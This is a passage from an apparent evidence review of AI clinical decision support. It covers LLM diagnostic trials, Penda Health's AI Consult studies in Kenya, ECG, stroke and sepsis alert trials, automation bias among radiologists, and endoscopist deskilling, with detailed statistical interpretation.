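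It is just as hard to tell how medical expertise affects the benefit of consulting a model. Students gained far more than experienced doctors, but they worked on different cases, including two that GPT-4o almost always solved. In the kidney trial, specialists and other doctors appeared to gain about equally, but Bentegeac and colleagues warn that the groups were too small to reveal moderate differences.

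The measured benefit of a model also depends on what the control group can consult. Goh and colleagues' control group could search the web and medical references, as doctors do at work. Bentegeac and colleagues note that their control group had no other resources, which may have made GPT-5's advice look more useful than it would be to a doctor with a reference site open. This effect could be large, since ordinary searching raised accuracy by nearly 12 points in ALLIANCE.

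### The average gain

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel) covers 15 studies published up to June 2025, with 498 doctors and 7,274 case evaluations. On average, doctors diagnosed more accurately with a language model than without one (Hedges' g = 0.20, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.29). This small gain would move a doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

The average effect, a g of 0.20, equals roughly 3 points on Goh and colleagues' marking scale, based on the spread of scores they used to plan their trial. That is well inside their confidence interval and too small for a study of 50 doctors to detect reliably. Their result is therefore close to the average. The Pakistani result is more unusual, at about nine times the average.

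Clinicians also did modestly better with AMIE, a medical language model. Barone and colleagues describe a study in which 20 clinicians worked on 302 published cases, listing up to ten possible diagnoses for each. The lists included the right diagnosis 51.7% of the time with AMIE and 44.4% with ordinary searching. A ten-item list is a lenient test, because a doctor still has to decide which disease to treat.

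The interval of 0.12 to 0.29 shows how precisely the studies estimate the average, but it is much less useful for predicting the result at the next hospital that tries a language model. A prediction interval gives the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, and it widens when results vary as much as they do here. With the two accuracy studies that Wang and colleagues could pool, almost any result remained possible in a new study.

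Their figures on time are also inconclusive. Across three studies, clinicians took 0.4 minutes longer with a language model, but the interval ran from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Doctors using AI were much faster in ALLIANCE and slower in the management trial. The students in Roemer and colleagues' trial took 505 seconds per case with GPT-4o and 287 without it, although those with GPT-4o had to answer each case twice.

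### How well the models do alone

Newer models have strengthened the evidence that AI can outperform doctors on written cases. In 2026, Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks, including real cases from an emergency department. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that such models may be most useful for second opinions early in a patient's care, when doctors have little information. A second opinion would be valuable then because an early mistake can misdirect a patient's care for days.

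AMIE was also tested on 100 simulated patients, each with several visits, in a 2026 study that Barone and colleagues describe. Specialists judged its management decisions to be at least about as good as those of 21 primary care doctors.

However, Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians were more experienced. A review that large inevitably includes many older models, so the 33% probably understates what today's models can do. The models' age doesn't as easily explain why they outperformed people less often on more realistic tasks.

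When a model is given a vignette, much of the diagnostic work has already been done. Someone has taken the history, examined the patient, ordered sensible tests and left out most of what turned out not to matter. A real patient may forget to mention a medicine, and the notes may contradict each other. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports that Brodeur and colleagues consider image interpretation and bedside assessment still challenging for current systems, and want trials in real care. A model's 92% on a vignette is therefore weak evidence about how it would do with a patient who has just walked in, but better evidence about what a doctor could gain by consulting it after collecting the facts.

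Most of the trials in this section used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and newer models have surpassed even GPT-5. Doctors who consult a current model will probably score higher than the doctors in these trials, because more of the advice will be right. It is less certain that they will get closer to the model's own score. In the kidney trial, participants had 178 chances to correct a mistake by following GPT-5's advice, and they missed more than half of them.

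Repeating Goh and colleagues' trial with a current model would show how much has changed. The six cases were unpublished, and doctors without AI have scored 74% and 75% on them in two trials, a steady baseline. But GPT-4 already scored about 90% on them, so researchers would need harder cases to tell whether doctors can still add anything to the best models.

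## Do patients do better when clinicians have AI support?

Trials that use written cases can only show whether doctors give better answers. Researchers have to follow thousands of real patients to find out whether patients benefit. The most detailed evidence on language models comes from clinics in Kenya, where two studies of the same tool found better notes and decisions but no clear improvement in patients' health. Two large hospital trials of other kinds of AI did find better outcomes, with fewer deaths in one and fewer strokes and heart attacks in the other.

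### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and records more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers treat everything from babies' fevers to high blood pressure.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its current tool, AI Consult. In 2019 Penda began adding fixed reminders for some common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, and with other quality efforts under way, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the reminders covered few conditions. In 2024 Penda added a button that asked a language model for feedback on the visit. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice.

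The version used in both studies runs automatically. When a clinician moves on from a completed part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends everything entered so far, except the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines, facts about the clinics and sample alerts. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

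Penda had trouble getting the timing right. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. It also had to stop the model from raising red alerts over every gap in a patient's history, because clinicians start to ignore a tool that interrupts too often. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, still trigger a red alert.

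Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the tool worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert could help without giving the right diagnosis, because it prompted a check that took her a few seconds.

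### Fewer errors in the records

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from late January to mid-April 2025. Korom and colleagues collected data on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and 108 physicians graded the records from 5,666 of those visits without knowing who had used AI. The table covers visits from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

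| Type of error | Reduction with AI | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11 |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 14 |

These figures imply that the graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, only 4.3% of those treated without AI and 3.8% of those treated with it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up questions. Still, most of the errors evidently didn't stop people from recovering, so AI could improve recovery only a little by preventing them.

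The graders also saw only the records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. If a clinician asked about a patient's earlier illnesses but didn't write down the answer, a grader might count an error that the patient never experienced. An alert that got the clinician to write it down would then fix the record without changing the care. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, which fits this explanation. But clinicians with AI also prescribed fewer wrong medicines, which is harder to explain by longer notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

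The alerts did little until Penda worked on getting clinicians to act on them. AI Consult ran silently for the clinicians without access, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, had respected clinicians coach their colleagues and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with AI and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards. Penda improved the software and the coaching at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

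For clinicians with AI, the share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes, though they may partly have learned what to write to prevent a red alert. Visits took longer with AI, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

### The randomised trial

A trial designed mainly to measure patients' health began four days after that rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients they followed.

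Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. A case counted as a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event.

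Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so AI may have reduced the odds or raised them slightly.

The records again improved with AI. In the panel's review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But clinicians with AI did no better on specific checks of their care. They were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever or to diagnose malnutrition in young children. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.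 Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but the one for blood pressure covered more than 5,500. So it is plausible that some of the improvement was in how clinicians described their care, as in the earlier study.

AI Consult cost about 4 US cents per patient, and patients with AI-supported clinicians spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group were hospitalized or died, and an independent review attributed none of these events to the tool. These results are reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones.

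### Why the adjusted result favours AI

Patients whose clinicians had AI had slightly more failures in the raw figures but fewer after adjustment. This can happen when the two groups are distributed differently across clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the clinicians weren't spread evenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the group without AI, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%.

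In a hypothetical example with two clinics, AI reduces failures at both, but most patients whose clinicians use AI attend the clinic where failures are more common.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 2,400 failed (3.0%) | 32 of 800 failed (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 16 of 1,600 failed (1.0%) | 48 of 3,200 failed (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 88 of 4,000 failed (2.2%) | 80 of 4,000 failed (2.0%) |

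Comparing the totals makes AI look harmful, because it partly compares clinic A with clinic B. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic. The trial's model also compared patients seen by the same clinician, so one clinician with an unusual number of failures would influence the result less than in the raw totals.

Agweyu and colleagues give no failure rates by clinic, so the uneven mix is a likely but unproven explanation. The adjusted figure is still the better estimate, but it is imprecise. Michigan Public reported it as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the raw rate was higher with AI.

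Estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of 16. The model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 favourable estimates aren't independent confirmations.

### Too few patients to tell

Suppose AI really does cut treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. The number of patients a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this is roughly:

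n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual standard for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. Putting in 0.020 and 0.015 gives 7.84 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group.

That figure applies when patients are randomised individually. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient provides less new information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the sample size by 1.5, which would raise the requirement to about 16,000 per group. They analysed about 4,700 per group because they had planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that clinicians could ignore.

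The trial's estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. That is the same size as the fall in the calculation, which the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting. The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as hospitalisation and death, would take more than 100,000 patients.

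The benefit may also be small because many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may barely change outcomes for such patients. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the earlier rollout. If they learned from it, as Korom and colleagues believe, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

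### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

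So under-reliance was far more common than bad advice, but the clinicians were sometimes right to hold back. The panel considered 284 responses justified, and clinicians had fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so in at least 89 they had a good reason not to follow all of it. The panel may have missed other good reasons, such as a drug being out of stock, if nobody wrote them down. Clinicians can also find advice appropriate but not worth acting on. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong.

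Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to follow the alerts. This may have made the intervention weaker, but closer to what most clinics would provide.

Penda's reviewers thought that following red alerts from AI Consult might have prevented two deaths during the 2025 study. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician didn't have access to the tool. Running silently, it had raised several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other patient was a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. Red alerts recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the tool didn't yet display red alerts reliably. Even if the reviewers were right, preventing a few such deaths would hardly change the failure rate among 9,000 patients.

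Clinicians may also stop using a tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a system built from several language models. For four weeks, doctors in one unit of an emergency department could use it, while those in a parallel unit could not. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Across the 1,138 patients, the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

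Yesil attributes the falling use of SHAKED to fatigue, because the odds that a doctor opened it fell by 28% with each hour of a shift. Fatigue may explain the decline within a shift, but not the decline over the four weeks, since doctors presumably worked similar shifts throughout. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases SHAKED helped with. They were much more likely to use it when consulting radiologists. Length of stay is also a poor test of diagnostic advice, because patients spend much of their time waiting for tests and beds.

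### Fewer deaths after a heart-tracing alert

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues tested software in Taiwan that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The software warned the doctor when the risk score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. About 10% of emergency and ward patients scored that high.

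The trial covered 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without them. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of deaths over time, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* reports that none of the 88 previously published randomised trials of medical AI had deaths as its main outcome.

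According to Topol, about 7 deaths were avoided per 100 high-risk patients. These patients made up about a tenth of the total, so that amounts to about 7 per 1,000 patients overall, which is the whole difference between the groups. Doctors received alerts only about the high-risk patients, so this supports the view that the alerts caused the benefit.

It is less clear how the alerts saved lives. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4% without alerts. But that difference accounts for only about 2 of the 7 deaths avoided per 100 high-risk patients. The other avoided deaths would have been from other causes, so the alerts may have worked mainly by prompting doctors to watch very sick patients more closely. The upper end of the confidence interval for the overall result is also very close to 1, and some of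 the researchers may profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

ECG software doesn't always help. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomised trial of software that checks ECGs for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Doctors ordered a heart ultrasound, which would confirm the condition, for 17.1% of patients with AI and 17.3% without it. Death rates were also similar, at 4.3% with AI and 4.5% without. Because the software didn't lead doctors to order more ultrasounds, it was unlikely to reduce deaths.

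### Stroke care in China

Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomised 77 Chinese hospitals. The trial included 21,603 patients who had recently had an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). Doctors in 38 of the hospitals got software that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments. The other 39 provided their usual care.

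Within three months, 2.9% of patients in hospitals with the software had another stroke or a heart attack, or died from vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in hospitals without it (hazard ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). After a year, the figures were 4.0% and 5.5%. Serious bleeding, a risk of drugs that prevent clots, was no more common with the software. But overall deaths and disability did not differ significantly.

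The improvement in measured care looks too small to explain the drop in vascular events. Hospitals with the software delivered 91.4% of the recommended steps in care, compared with 89.8% in the others. Each patient was due seven or eight steps, so the difference comes to about 120 extra steps per 1,000 patients. For those to account for the 10 vascular events avoided per 1,000, one extra step in 12 would have to prevent an event within three months, which seems high. The software may have improved care in ways these measures didn't capture, such as matching the drug to the cause of the stroke. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, since randomising 77 hospitals balances the groups less reliably than randomising 21,603 patients.

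The trial tested the AI reading of scans and the treatment recommendations as part of one package, so it can't show how much the scan reading added. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports that doctors were trained to use the system and lists a technology company among the study's funders.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Early treatment helps, so sepsis is an obvious target for alerts. Sepsis alerts also gave an early warning that software isn't necessarily reliable just because many hospitals use it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that independent researchers tested a widely used model from Epic, an American maker of health records software. Its sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis,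 and its positive predictive value was 12%, meaning it raised about seven false alarms for every correct one. Coaching clinicians to follow most of those alerts would not make sense, because most were false.

A later system called TREWS has better results, though the evidence doesn't come from a randomised trial. In a study covering more than 590,000 patient encounters, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* treats this as evidence that alerts can improve outcomes, but both groups had alerts, so the study didn't compare patients with and without AI support. Clinicians may respond faster to patients whose sepsis is obvious and treatable, and more slowly on wards short of staff, where patients would do worse anyway.

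*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies examined what happened in practice as well as accuracy. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with an AI alert, compared with about 60% without one. Time to antibiotics is a process measure, although it is more relevant than the quality of written notes.

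### What separates the successes

The three trials with the best evidence on patients' outcomes look less different when their results are side by side.

| Trial | Patients analysed | Poor outcome with AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: death within 90 days | 15,965 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Zhang and colleagues: vascular event within 3 months | 21,603 | 2.9% | 3.9% | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
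| Agweyu and colleagues: treatment failure within 14 days | 9,347 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

The first two ratios are hazard ratios and the third is an odds ratio, but for uncommon outcomes they are close enough to compare. The Kenyan estimate lies between those of the two successful trials. Whether a trial here succeeded or had a null result depended partly on its number of patients. Zhang and colleagues' *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* set a target of 21,689 patients to detect a 26% reduction. MASAI also shows the effect of trial size, as it was large enough to exclude a big rise in interval cancers but not to establish a fall.

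Size is only part of the explanation. The ECG alert picked out a small group of very sick patients whom the hospital could help at once. The alert didn't have to identify the disease, because closer monitoring and intensive care help with many diseases. The stroke patients had a known risk of another stroke, and there are drugs that reduce it. AI Consult covered everything from rashes to chest pain, so any benefit to the few patients in danger was averaged over thousands who would have recovered anyway.

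An alert also has to lead to something that wouldn't otherwise have happened. AI moved some chest X-rays up the queue without bringing forward the next scan, and the lists of likely dropouts in Guatemala failed in a similar way. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a similar problem in England, where software selected people for tests for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Doctors diagnosed it or a related condition in 5.6% of high-risk people invited for tests and 4.9% of similar people who weren't invited, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had the tests, the figure was 9.4%. The software couldn't help people who were invited but didn't attend. However, people who attend may differ from those who don't, so the higher figure doesn't prove that testing everyone would have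 doubled the number of diagnoses.

Researchers could look for a benefit from AI Consult without recruiting 100,000 patients by focusing on visits that trigger a red alert. They could identify similar visits in the comparison group by running the software without showing clinicians its alerts, much as Lin and colleagues could identify high-risk patients in both groups. The result may be clearer in these visits, because in the 2025 study AI reduced diagnostic errors by 31.5% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, about twice the reduction across all visits. But clinicians with AI learn to avoid red alerts, so the red-alert visits in the two groups would gradually become less alike. Researchers would have to recruit clinicians who were new to the tool and compare their patients before the clinicians with AI had learned to avoid many alerts.

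## What does AI advice do to the human's own judgement?

Clinicians may learn from AI advice, as those in Nairobi perhaps did, but it can also do harm. A person may abandon a correct answer because of a wrong suggestion, ignore a correct one, or become worse at doing the job without the software. Controlled experiments clearly show that wrong suggestions mislead people. The evidence on lost skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, and the findings conflict.

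### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested BI-RADS category. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

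| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, so the inexperienced group would have done better by copying them all. They followed most of the wrong suggestions but went against a fifth of the right ones, so the same people relied on the AI both too much and too little within one sitting.

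The drop from 80% to 20%, often quoted as the damage done by bad advice, overstates that damage because nobody in the experiment worked without advice. Correct suggestions presumably raised the higher score, and a radiologist working alone would probably have scored somewhere between the two.

The software was also wrong unusually often, in 12 of 40 suggestions. Sánchez points out that this is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. If only 3% of suggestions had been wrong and the inexperienced radiologists had reacted to them in the same way, they would have rated about 78% of the mammograms correctly. But if errors had been that rare, they might have been more likely to accept each wrong suggestion, because they would have had less reason to check the software.

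A person can follow advice and still use their own judgement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed a rating after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often they said they trusted it more than their first impression. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI. These changes are worrying in a different way, because a doctor who makes the same mistake as the software could become more confident in it without looking at the image again.

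### When the software marks nothing

Software can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten British breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial product that marks suspicious regions, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers chose cases on which the software often failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

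The AI software failed to mark 14 of the cancers. Without the software, readers found a median of 71% of these, or about ten. With it, they found 39%, or five or six.

Even on the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% when they read alone to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, in which six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when reading alone, but only two did with AI. The software had put three marks on her images, but it scored two at 35% for suspicion and the third at 10%. The readers may have taken such low scores as a sign that the marked areas were probably harmless, in which case they were following the software here too.

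Everyone read without AI first, so readers might also have called back fewer women the second time for reasons unrelated to the marks. That alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. If it were the whole explanation, readers should also have found fewer of the 26 cancers that the software did mark.

Readers searched slightly less with AI, but it seems more likely that some missed the cancers because they looked straight at them and, seeing no mark, decided they were nothing. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane argues that the eye-tracking data explain the result because they show that readers searched less. But on cancers the software missed, readers' gaze settled 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a difference of about one glance in a 30-second reading.

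The harm this does depends on how many cancers the software misses. If it misses 10 in every 100, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls by 32 percentage points, readers would overlook about three more cancers. The marks on the other 90 would have to help them find more than three extra cancers to make up for this. In the Swedish screening trial, overall sensitivity was higher with AI, so something else more than outweighed any harm from the missing marks.

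### Is the problem AI, or advice?

Written advice from language models can also mislead doctors. Sánchez describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians and planted serious errors in the suggestions available to them for three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others.

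The course didn't fully protect these physicians from bad AI advice, but it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The comparison group also received AI advice, but without the planted errors, so the trial measures the harm from bad advice relative to ordinary advice, not the overall effect of using AI.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling this automation bias. They argue that it is the ordinary effect of wrong information, since people who reason from false premises tend to reach false conclusions, wherever the premises came from. An experiment that Sánchez cites supports them. The same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

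I find the objection persuasive as an account of the psychology.

Colleagues can also mislead doctors, so doctors would not be safe from bad advice if they went back to asking each other. This matters less for a hospital's decisions, because a colleague's bad advice affects one doctor and one patient, whereas a fault in widely used software reaches every clinic that runs it.

Doctors sometimes resist wrong AI suggestions. Participants in the kidney trial almost never abandoned a correct answer because of one. However, most of them were specialists who had already committed to an answer, and the AI's errors were its own, not ones planted for the study.

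### Experience and individual differences

Very experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, found such readers harder to sway. Its nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI marks. The table covers scans on which the AI had marked something harmless.

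| Readers | Rated the scan unremarkable without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The type of advice may explain the difference, since an expert can check a marked spot more easily than a BI-RADS category, which sums up the whole image. But the aneurysm study had only nine readers, so those in the very experienced group may just have been unusually reluctant to change their minds.

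Experience also seems to protect people less when the software fails to mark something, since the British readers had many years of practice and still overlooked cancers it had missed.

Individuals differ a great deal even when they use the same software in the same job, as the radiologists with the lung-clot software did. A hospital that looked only at its average rejection rate could miss both the doctors who trust the software too much and those who trust it too little, because the two groups would cancel out in the average.

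### Right advice given too little weight

In the radiologist experiments mentioned earlier, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading.

The second, less familiar mistake is to count the same evidence twice. In an invented example, a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone examines the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow on it and puts the chance at 80%, while the AI, using the same image, puts it at 20%. If the two had used separate evidence of equal strength, their estimates would cancel out and leave 50%. But if the AI's estimate already reflects the shadow, along with other features that make it look harmless, the best estimate is 20%. A radiologist who settles on 50% has then counted the shadow twice.

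If a radiologist and an AI each put the chance of disease at 80% based on separate evidence, the combined chance rises to 94%. If both are reacting to the same shadow on the scan, it should stay close to 80%. A radiologist who treats shared evidence as separate therefore becomes too confident when the AI agrees with her, and stays too close to her own view when it disagrees.

Other studies also suggest that people rely too little on AI advice. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested 12 breast-screening radiologists from ten institutions with and without AI. In a commentary quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Wolfe observes that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists using it, and that they "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation". The qualification "in this situation"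 matters because Wolfe knew how well the AI had done on these cases and the radiologists didn't.

Under-reliance was a larger problem than over-reliance in several studies in earlier sections, including those of the knee radiologists, the kidney specialists and the clinicians at Penda. The experiments on automation bias can't show which is more common in practice, because the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong. If software is right 95% of the time, a doctor has 19 chances to reject good advice for every chance to accept bad advice. The doctor may therefore reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, even if they are far more likely to accept a given wrong suggestion than to reject a given right one.

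### Losing a skill: the Polish study

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres installed polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

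| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex and for differences between endoscopists.

In the last column, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in slightly fewer patients than they had before it arrived, though that difference could be chance. If the software helps, they should have found adenomas in more patients. They may have become less careful even with the software on, or something else may have lowered detection whether or not it was on.

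A heavier workload is a plausible explanation for the fall in the detection rate of precancerous growths. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, soon after the software arrived. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tiredness or shorter appointments could explain the fall. The study had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this. The mix of patients may also have changed, and nobody had recorded why more than a third of them needed the examination.

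Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that randomised trials of polyp-detecting software may exaggerate its benefit. The endoscopists in the comparison group often use the software on other patients, which may make them worse at finding polyps without it. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether the fall in detection is real and whether the AI caused it.

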